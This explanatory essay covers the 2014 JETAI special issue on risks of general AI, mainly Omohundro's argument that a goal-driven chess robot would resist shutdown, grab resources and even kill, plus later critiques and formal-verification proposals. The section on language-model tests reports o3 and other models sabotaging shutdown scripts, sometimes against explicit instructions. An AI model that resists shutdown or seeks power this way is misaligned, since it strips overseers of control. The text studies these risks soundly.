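# The Journal of Experimental &amp; Theoretical Artificial Intelligence and its 2014 issue on the risks of general AI

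## What is the journal, and how was its issue on AI risk made and received?

"Risks of General Artificial Intelligence" is a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI), an academic journal published by Taylor & Francis. It came out in 2014 as volume 26, number 3. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, edited the issue and wrote its opening editorial. The nine papers that follow all began as talks at a conference in Oxford in December 2012. They are about what could go wrong if people build machines that think as well as humans do, or better, and what people could do about it beforehand.

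Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does only one. A superintelligence is far more intelligent than humans in nearly all respects. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it, and an agent with one picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest numbers.

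### The journal and its editor

JETAI began in 1989, and in 2014 it was a minor journal by the usual measure, impact factor, which is the average number of citations in a year to papers from the previous two years. Its impact factor for 2013 was 0.527, according to the journal's contents page for *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The figure had risen to 2.34 by 2020 and has since fallen to 1.7, according to MyHuiban's listing for the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. The same listing gives 4.6 for *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals.

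The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* has narrowed its scope. It once invited theoretical and applied work from every subfield, from games and perception to knowledge representation, according to an older version of the publisher's page. The editors now want contributions to the theory, methods or core concepts of AI, and they reject papers that merely apply conventional methods. The current list of topics includes ethical AI, which was not listed on the older page.

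Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, edited JETAI for many years and was still editor-in-chief in the early 2020s, with Li Pheng Khoo of Nanyang Technological University and Antonio Lieto of the University of Turin as deputies. Dietrich thinks human extinction would be a good thing if people first built something better than themselves, which is close to the opposite of the worry about AI behind the 2014 issue.

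Dietrich argued for building the better machines in a six-page JETAI paper, "Homo sapiens 2.0: Why we should build the better robots of our nature" (2001). Dietrich set out the whole proposal, including human extinction, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. Dietrich argues there that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species and treat each other badly, and that much of the bad behaviour, including child abuse and rape, has evolutionary roots that education will not change. (A draft of the essay refers readers to the JETAI paper for a fuller treatment that includes sexism and racism.) But Dietrich thinks human art and science deserve to survive. If the mind is a kind of computation, as Dietrich holds, then researchers will eventually find its algorithms, and they could build machines that keep the good parts and leave out at least some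 of the bad ones. After that, Dietrich writes, people should "exit, stage left".

A longer version, *Homo Sapiens 2.0*, became a chapter in the 2011 Cambridge collection *Machine Ethics*. Sympathy is the key ingredient there. Dietrich describes moral growth as a "Copernican turn", in which a person comes to see that others matter because they are beings like oneself, and thinks engineers could give machines this capacity. Dietrich does not expect this soon, and puts human-level AI many decades or even centuries away.

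In the 2007 essay, the objection Dietrich takes most seriously is that machines with a purely scientific outlook would feel no awe, and so would make no art and no deep science. He replies that the unsolved problems of philosophy, above all consciousness, would give them plenty to wonder at. A more basic difficulty is that the proposal needs builders who can choose what their machines will care about, and the 2014 issue is mainly about why that is hard. The evolutionary premise is also doubtful, since the 2011 chapter itself describes whole societies coming to see slavery and discrimination as wrong. Müller's editorial does not mention the proposal.

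### The Oxford conference

The issue came out of the conference "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", or AGI-Impacts, held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. A notice on PhilEvents described it as the first conference on its subject. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale threats to humanity, hosted it through the Oxford Martin School. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Müller organised it.

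They ran AGI-Impacts alongside AGI-12, the fifth annual meeting of a small community of researchers. These researchers wanted to return to AI's original aim of general intelligence when nearly everyone else worked on specialised systems. About 150 people came to AGI-12, and Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, reports that the vast majority stayed for AGI-Impacts. The audience for the talks on the dangers of AGI were therefore largely people interested in building it, and Müller thanks them for their openness.

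The call for papers invited work on how to predict the impact of superintelligent machines, which directions of research to avoid, and how to achieve rigour in a "non-experimental academic field". The Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that worked on AI risk, offered the $1,000 "2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper" for work on safe designs or goals for AGI. PhilEvents' call for *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* also announced a JETAI volume for 2013, but it did not appear until 2014.

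The two keynote speakers were Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. Schneier drew on the book *Liars and Outliers* to argue that security depends on establishing and maintaining trust, which many parties, including state agents, undermine. Omohundro spoke about the dangers of autonomous systems.

The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. With the two keynotes, that made 13 possible papers. Nine arrived in time and passed a further review by Müller, which included a check with plagiarism software. These were Omohundro's keynote paper and eight of the accepted submissions; Schneier's keynote was not included. Peer review was probably lighter than the term suggests. The call had asked for abstracts of 400 to 800 words, so the anonymous reviewers seem to have judged abstracts, and only the editor reviewed the finished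 papers. Omohundro's paper, which became by far the most read, was invited. Two of the other eight had authors from the host institute. Sandberg wrote one, and Armstrong wrote the other with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run the practical side of the conference.

Omohundro's paper opens the issue with a chess robot whose harmless goal leads it to do harm. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh check famous predictions about AI, and the sociologist Ted Goertzel asks what path could lead from narrow to general AI. Miles Brundage describes the limits of machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into a machine. Roman Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, Alexey Potapov with Sergey Rodionov, and András Kornai each discuss a way to give a machine good goals or keep them good. Sandberg's closing paper is about the moral status of simulated brains. Most submissions turned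 out to be about risks, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title.

### Müller's editorial

Müller makes the case for worrying in about a page. He argues that there is no reason to treat human-level intelligence as a ceiling. AI seems to be developing faster and faster, and intelligent machines would speed it up further. If machines far above the human level arrive, people may lose control of their own future. Müller says this argument doesn't depend on believing that AGI research is on the right track, because a small chance is enough when the stakes include human extinction. Passengers would get off a plane if they learned it had a 3% chance of crashing, and the same 3% is ample reason to fund some research.

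The 3% is an illustration; Müller does not offer it as an estimate. (For a real figure the editorial turns to a survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which experts gave better than even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050.) And the plane makes the argument look stronger than it is. Roughly, research is worth its cost C when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss, and r is the fraction of the danger that the research would remove. For the passenger r is 1, because someone who gets off the plane will not die in the crash. For research on AI risk in 2014 nobody knew r, and Müller says later in the same editorial that there is "a serious question whether rigorous work is even possible at this point". One can answer that with extinction in the balance L is so large that even a tiny r will do. But then a tiny p will do as well, and the 3% drops out of the argument.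 What remains is a good reason to spend a little money finding out whether r is above zero, which is about as much as a conference and a journal issue needed.

Under the heading of outlook, Müller adds two notes. In the first, he is glad that the word "singularity" is falling out of use. It is a popular name for the point at which self-improving machines drive progress beyond human control. No author in the issue uses it for the future of AI, and only one submission had it in a title. Müller considers the term more or less discredited among academics, apart from a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers and the debate that followed. He associates it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a techno-optimism that overlooks the risks. The Singularity Institute, which had provided the conference prize, had by then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Müller takes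 this as a sign that the term is losing favour.

Müller's second note is more critical of the issue's own contents. He argues that proposals to make a superintelligence friendly, confine it, or trust it to be good all assume that it will be an agent with goals, "rather like us", when it might have no goals and no individuality. He cites older philosophical critiques of AI by Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, and later work on how thinking depends on having a body, as reasons to doubt that AI will move towards full agency. A program can have a utility function in the technical sense, but Müller doubts that anything can really have goals unless it can feel pleasure and pain. If an AI can feel them, people owe it moral consideration, and controlling it becomes partly a question of how to treat it.

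Omohundro's argument depends on a machine choosing actions by their expected results, and such a machine could do damage whether or not it felt anything. The puzzle about pleasure therefore matters more for ethics than for safety. Müller leaves open the simpler question of whether advanced AI will be a goal-directed agent at all, which affects most of the papers.

Müller also admits how little researchers knew about what they were studying. Calling a system "intelligent" reveals little about it, because intelligence does not lie on a single scale. A far greater intelligence might also remain beyond human understanding, however much people learned about it. Müller fears that work in these conditions could end up looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". In the editorial, he defends such work only on the grounds that cautious progress is better than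 none.

### Chess robots in the press

Little of this caution reached the public. In April 2014 Taylor & Francis promoted Omohundro's paper with a press release, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, on the newswire Cision. It begins by advising readers to think twice before beating a computer at chess, because "It could be a very sore loser!" It then makes a comparison with the *Terminator* films, lists four kinds of behaviour to expect from a rational machine (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement), and ends with Omohundro's recommendation that engineers develop provably safe systems first. The opening joke gets the argument wrong. Omohundro's robot resists being switched off because it can't win games without power, not because it resents losing, as a later quotation in the release makes clear.

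On 19 April the psychology news site PsyPost ran the text under the publisher's byline, as *Autonomous machines: Are chess robots leading to Judgment Day?* (2014). A year later Taylor & Francis published a comic strip about a sophisticated chess robot, to coincide with the film *Terminator Genisys*. Omohundro shared the strip on a personal blog, in *Taylor Francis comic strip could a chess robot cause judgement day* (2015). A reader pointed out there that Ambrose Bierce had written a story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor, "Moxon's Master", more than a century before. Omohundro had not come across the story.

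The publisher's counts of article views end on 9 June 2015, a month before that blog post. The Altmetric scores in the third column measure attention in news and social media.

| Contribution | Views | Altmetric score | Citations (CrossRef) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | 17,559 | 148 | 2 |
| Sandberg | 2,020 | 77 | 1 |
| Müller's editorial | 1,075 | 1 | 0 |
| Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh | 702 | 4 | 1 |
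| Brundage | 526 | 7 | 1 |
| Ted Goertzel | 194 | 5 | 1 |
| Yampolskiy | 144 | none shown | 1 |
| Potapov and Rodionov | 97 | none shown | 1 |
| Kornai | 62 | none shown | 2 |
| Ben Goertzel | 52 | none shown | 1 |

Omohundro's paper had about 78% of the total of 22,431. All nine papers went online within six weeks of each other, so a head start does not explain the gap. The press release surely explains much of it, since it sent readers straight to a free copy, though the paper is also the easiest in the issue to understand and its subject is the easiest to picture.

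Scholars were slower to cite the papers. After a year, Kornai's paper had 62 views and as many citations as Omohundro's. The other seven papers had one citation each, which may well have come from Müller's editorial, since it cites all nine.

### A review and a book

In 2021 JETAI published a systematic review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, which gives some idea of the 2014 issue's later influence in the journal. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles and found 136 records, or 97 without duplicates. They kept 11 after screening and added five from the bibliographies, for a total of 16. Only one of these, Brundage's, comes from the 2014 issue, and the review does not cite Omohundro.

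The review's method explains much of this. The search required a phrase such as "artificial general intelligence" or "strong AI", which Omohundro's title, "Autonomous technology and the greater human good", does not contain. The rules also excluded papers that dealt only with system designs or only with arrival dates, which may have excluded the papers by Ben Goertzel and by Armstrong and colleagues. Books were ruled out too, although one of the 16 items appears in the reference list as a chapter in an edited volume. A paper's absence from the review is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence.

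The reviewers, McLean and colleagues, took from Brundage a warning that machine ethics cannot simply be added on top of an existing technical core, and a recommendation to look at the social setting in which people and AGIs would meet. They placed the paper under one of their six categories of risk, AGIs with poor ethics, morals and values. Half of the 16 items they reviewed were philosophical discussions like Brundage's, and few described what the dangerous system would do or what goals it would have. The reviewers called for more formal modelling of risks and an agreed vocabulary. *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), from the MIT AI Risk Repository, featured their categories as one of the frameworks in the repository's collection.

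The issue had meanwhile become a book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from CRC Press. Müller (2016) explains there that the issue drew about 20,000 downloads from the journal's site in its first year and by then included three of JETAI's five most downloaded papers, so the publishers suggested a book. Judging by the distribution of views, they were responding mostly to interest in one paper. Müller also calls the book the first edited volume on the risks of AI. That is true only on a strict reading, because the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Müller cites, already had a chapter on friendly AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

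Chapters 2 to 10 are the nine papers in the same order, and the opening editorial reuses much of the original. The last two chapters, whose titles are given in the bookseller preigu's listing (2020), are new. In "Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff", Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run AGI-Impacts, considers what to do if AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence very quickly. In "Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Artificial Intelligence", Mark Bishop argues that superintelligence is not a danger because machines will never have consciousness, understanding or insight, and that we should worry instead about the military use of AI.

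By then, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had signed a warning in the press. In the new editorial, Müller sees a split forming between people who study the ordinary ethics of AI and people who study existential risk, and criticizes both. Müller complains that those who study existential risk deal with consciousness and meaning in a footnote. Müller thinks the opposite mistake is to stick to those traditional problems, as if nothing about AI's future could be learned from its actual successes. Since either Bishop or Bostrom might be right, Müller wants research on the consequences of superintelligence to continue, while keeping in view the arguments about what machines cannot do.

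## Why would a machine with a harmless goal do harm?

In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), the paper that drew most of the issue's readers, Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to do things that hurt people. Omohundro had presented the core of this argument at the first AGI conference, in Memphis in 2008. The 2014 paper adds an explanation of why people will build such machines anyway and a plan for building them safely.

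### From missile defence to expected utility

The argument is, first, that a system that needs a person to approve each new action can act no faster than that person, which is too slow for high-frequency trading or missile defence. Second, a program that runs a small web business by itself costs almost nothing to duplicate, while a business that needs staff costs a lot. Omohundro (2013) concluded that these pressures would produce very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so". This conclusion appears in a series of blog posts, drawn partly from the preprint, that ends with *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*.

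What would their designers aim for? Omohundro's example is Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. "Stop every rocket" is therefore a bad goal. The controller has to weigh the likely harm against the cost of firing, and a designer with lives at stake will want it to do so consistently. Economists describe consistent choice of this kind as maximising expected utility. For each available action a, the system works out

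EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

and picks the action with the highest total. The sum runs over all possible outcomes o; P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the system takes the action, and U(o) is its utility. In Omohundro's full version an outcome is a whole sequence of sensory inputs over N time steps, and the calculation assumes that the system will also choose the best action at every later step.

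Real machines can only approximate this, because the straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations for S possible inputs, A possible actions and N time steps. Ten inputs, ten actions and twenty time steps need about 10^41 operations. Omohundro argues that the approximation improves as a system gets more computing power, and that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser behaves in the same troubling ways as a perfect one.

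The 2008 talk reached the same conclusion by a different argument, which is the one critics have mostly attacked. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles for ever, using up time and fuel and ending up no better off. Under the expected utility theorem, any agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is open to some loss of this sort. Omohundro infers that a machine able to rewrite itself will remove such weaknesses, and so turn itself into a maximiser even if nobody built it as one.

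### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro considers a robot whose utility function counts only chess games won against good players. He derives a set of subgoals from this function and calls them drives because a system will act on them unless something in its design counteracts them.

A chess robot wins no games while unplugged, so preventing someone from unplugging it has high expected utility. If the person keeps trying, killing them has even higher expected utility, and the utility function contains no penalty for murder. This self-protection drive also extends to the utility function itself. A robot that starts to value checkers will play less chess, so the chess robot resists the change. However, a system facing destruction might accept a partial change of goals, as a criminal might accept rehabilitation to avoid prison. The same reasoning leads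 to replication, since losing one copy matters less when others are running, and several copies may win more games than one.

The drive to acquire resources arises because computing power helps the robot search for moves, and money buys chess books and tutors. The robot could get these resources through trade, but also by breaking into computers and robbing banks. The drive for efficiency is the mildest of the four. Developing a better search algorithm uses resources once but helps in every later game, so the robot should look for improvements early, and eventually redesign itself. The logic is the same in the blog post and the published paper, but the blog post lists self-improvement as a separate drive and puts replication under self-protection, while the paper's abstract names replication and leaves out self-improvement.

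An example with invented numbers shows how little the first step requires. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it stays on, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any. Disabling the switch would take as long as playing 10 games and would cut the chance of a shutdown to 10%.

| Action | Chance of staying on | Games won if on | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
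| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Disable the switch | 0.9 | 990 | 891 |

The robot disables the switch because doing so wins more games, not because it is afraid. The designer might then add a penalty of 400 wins for tampering, which lowers the value of tampering from 891 wins to 491, and the robot leaves the switch alone. But a penalty that works in a small test can fail when more games are at stake. With 100,000 games, tampering is worth 89,591 wins after the penalty and leaving the switch alone is worth 50,000, so the robot disables the switch again.

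In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complains that a nine-year-old nephew follows this reasoning easily, while some adults in lecture audiences stood up and screamed at it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that chess programs don't work like this, because they search only over chess moves and their goals mean nothing outside that space. If someone extends the search to off switches and bank accounts, the dangerous behaviour is no surprise, because the designer has made it possible. This is right about chess programs but less reassuring about the systems Omohundro had in mind, since the commercial point of an autonomous agent is that it can act on many things its designer did not list.

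### Could, or very likely will?

In the same issue, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) criticise the argument for these drives. Their paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, uses Omohundro's 2008 paper as one of five case studies and splits its thesis into two claims. The weak claim is that an AI of no special design could end up with the drives. They think this is nearly certain, because each step from the chess goal to self-protection or resource gathering makes the machine better at what its builders asked for. The strong claim is that such an AI very likely would have the drives, which depends on assumptions that Omohundro did not defend.

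The first problem with the strong claim is that many humans don't show the drives, though they should if an AI could have any motivation that a human can have. People turn down high-powered careers. Few try to become more rational, and some avoid it on purpose. Financial traders during working hours are perhaps the closest humans come to being utility maximisers. Anyone who holds the strong claim must therefore believe either that superintelligent machines will have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Either might be true, but Armstrong and colleagues find no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper.

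They also doubt that a machine would choose to become a maximiser. Maximisers are "totalitarian" because they sacrifice anything outside the utility function for the smallest gain within it. A machine with a loose collection of values that it only partly understands might reasonably fear that writing them down as one function would permanently lose some of them. The threat of exploitation may not outweigh that fear. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they don't usually fall for the same trick repeatedly until they are ruined, and a machine that lost only small amounts would have little reason to change. The pressure to become a maximiser is strong only in a fiercely competitive environment. Groups may even agree to give up some individual rationality to get along.

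These two objections apply only partly to the 2014 paper, because there the designers make the machine rational from the start, so it need not convert itself. But the Iron Dome example does not give Omohundro's argument enough support, because a missile controller can maximise expected utility over rockets and interceptors without representing its own off switch.

Armstrong and colleagues' last point seems to me the one on which everything else depends.

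Any series of decisions maximises some utility function if the function is complicated enough, so calling a machine a maximiser isn't enough to predict what it will do. The frightening predictions depend on assuming that the function is simple, like a count of chess games, and leaves out nearly everything people care about. Armstrong and colleagues find this assumption reasonable because human morality is hard to encode and most proposed AI goals are simple. They recommend treating Omohundro's machine as an idealisation, like supply and demand curves in economics, so that a designer can explain how and why a particular system would depart from it.

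### Later arguments about power

Philosophers have since tried to find out how much follows from rationality alone. They usually discuss the drives under the name "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random and asks which choices become more likely. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later, but not towards self-preservation. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow would not give "better than even odds" that such an agent would promote its own survival. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject one of the drives that Gallow keeps, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an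 agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that on several definitions an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get one of the other three at random. A second option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first option, which lets it rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Predicting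 which option such agents will favour therefore requires knowing something about their goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can choose the one it likes best.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing power would be useful to a machine is not enough to show that the machine would do harm to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Omohundro's chess robot does rob the bank, because its utility function values nothing besides chess. Human extinction or permanent subjection would follow only if machines pursued power so single-mindedly that they accepted those outcomes, and Thorstad finds no good argument that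 they will.

Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It covers all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among its possible states, and shows that most of them favour states with more options. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. In response, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there, which would be an easy fix for the danger. One could object that a clever agent would see Dreamland as another form of shutdown, but that would mean counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. I think this is a serious problem for the theorem, though it doesn't affect the chess robot argument, since Omohundro starts from a given goal and doesn't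 count states.

Thorstad's evidence about present systems is weaker. GPT-4o was told to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer about how it would act is weak evidence of how it will act during a task.

### Tests on language models

Direct tests have become possible now that language models can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) centres on this development. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in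 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told the model to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

Unclear instructions could explain this resemblance to the chess robot. The models were told to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, but not which took priority. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the test that year with an instruction that shutdown took priority over the task, the sabotage by o3 stopped. Palisade later reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to leave it alone.

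The experiments support the weak claim, since nobody asked the models to protect themselves, yet some did while finishing a trivial job. But the results count against the simplest version of the strong claim. A pure maximiser of solved problems would act the same however clearly someone worded the request to stop, whereas o3's behaviour depended heavily on the wording.

### Proof as a remedy

Omohundro's remedy is mathematical proof. Formal methods use a precise model of a program and its hardware to prove that, within the model, the program will always meet a stated condition. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), Omohundro proposes modest conditions for the first systems: they should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified circumstances, and limit their self-improvement so that the other conditions continue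 to hold. A chess robot under these limits could not buy more computers, even if doing so would increase its expected utility.

Omohundro acknowledges a weakness in such proofs: "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on." Researchers had recently used one virtual machine to extract a secret key from another on the same computer by watching how the processor used its cache. A proof that ignored the cache would not have ruled out this attack. A machine with a motive to break its limits would look for such gaps, so Omohundro also wants its utility function to favour obeying those limits. Even then, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, so the most anyone can prove about a physical device is that it is very unlikely to fail.

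Limited systems will not do everything people want from AI, so Omohundro proposes a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Limited, proven systems would help design and verify less limited successors, which would then help with the next ones. The early systems would act like the wooden frame that supports a stone arch until it can stand by itself. They would also model human values and forms of government, which would be difficult because nobody knows how to specify those values.

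The strategy must also work when some people ignore it. Anyone with the design of a powerful system could make it destructive by changing its utility function, and a system without safety limits can use its resources more freely than one that has them. Omohundro compares such systems to forest fires, which are easy to put out only at the start. Detecting them early may require pervasive surveillance, and he hopes machines could watch for precisely defined dangers while provably keeping everything else private.

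In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a broader plan, which they trace partly to the JETAI paper and call the only path to controllable AGI. Software would carry a proof that it met its specification, and hardware would run only software that had one. An AI could write both the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, which can be short. One existing checker is 300 lines of Python. People would still write the specification, with help from AI. The attraction is that nobody has to trust the AI, since even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model.

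The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Tegmark and Omohundro also want DNA synthesis machines that provably make nothing harmful. Dickson takes this to require simulating a virus in a human body for years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

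One commenter on Dickson's essay thought this unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Omohundro also replied, arguing that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify every possible system. He added that they don't have to simulate everything either, since they build safe bridges using equations, tables of materials and design rules, and a computer could check that a new bridge follows the rules. The bridge example is a good answer to the charge that proof is useless outside pure software. But engineers trust those rules because of long experience with bridges, including some that collapsed, and nobody has comparable experience with machines more intelligent than their designers. Similarly, a guarantee based on a list of pathogens doesn't cover a harmful sequence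 that is not on the list.

In the same exchange Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro had pointed to a program that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. By the time of the exchange, AI systems were rapidly getting better at writing proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and Omohundro expected them soon to design systems and prove them safe quickly and cheaply. Such proofs would help most with the first stage of the scaffolding plan, where the conditions concern hardware, resources and shutdown. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but thinks many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what counts as safe. No one has written down exactly what "do no harm" requires, and finding proofs faster would not show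 whether they prove the right thing.

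## How far can predictions about AI be trusted?

Omohundro expected very powerful autonomous systems within about ten years, and Müller's editorial cites experts who thought machines would probably surpass people by 2050. In the issue's second paper, Armstrong and colleagues propose ways to judge predictions about AI, apply them to five famous cases, and conclude that dates for the arrival of AI contain "little useful information".

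### Taking a prediction apart

For Armstrong and colleagues, any claim about future AI that could turn out false is a prediction. They sort predictions into four types:

- A timeline gives a date, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- A scenario says what will follow if something happens. For example, a human-level AI that is cheap to copy will cause mass unemployment.
- A plan says that a certain method will work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
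- "Issues and metastatements" are claims about a whole approach or the whole field. Omohundro's claim about drives is one, and so is any argument that AI is impossible.

People also reach their predictions in six ways. A causal model describes what causes what, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Taking the outside view means grouping AI with similar cases and expecting it to develop as they did. The other three methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictions combine several of these methods, often implicitly.

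Assessing a prediction about AI starts with finding a testable claim in it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a mind, because every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, while a person can see that the sentence is true. His argument puts no limit on what a machine could do, so nothing a machine did could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker claim that a machine could refute, namely that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs. They also point out that Lucas tacitly assumes a real program is a perfect reasoner that knows everything its axioms imply, though it may be more like a person, who copes with contradictions and misses things.

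Trends are harder to test because they come with no stated reasons. The paper offers a "counterfactual resiliency check" for them, which means imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. The economist Robin Hanson uses the timing of earlier great transformations of human life, including farming and industry, to predict when the next will come. But a different climate could have moved the start of farming, and a Europe without much coal might have industrialised later. Moore's law passes the check because it is hard to think of an event that would have broken it while technological civilisation carried on. However, the condition that civilisation carries on rules out most of the accidents that count against Hanson's prediction, and the result of any such check depends on the tester's own hunches about history.

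Armstrong and colleagues base their assessment of expert judgement on research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that performance depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback, and badly on unique problems where they never learn if they were right. Predicting AI is nearly always a problem of the second kind. An expert can improve by splitting the problem up, or by designing a simple model and using it to make the forecast. When the prediction comes from an outsider, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that readers judge the argument as if someone else had written it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

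### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these in 2012 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, and the JETAI paper repeats their results. When dates after 2100 were left out, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The dates showed no sign of converging. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

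The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the dataset recorded how each person had reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry, but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have read "expert authority" as "is an expert". Their counts of expert and non-expert predictions match the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" and the 33 that were not. As a result, some people appeared on both sides of the comparison, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups.

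| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, though the data are very sparse.

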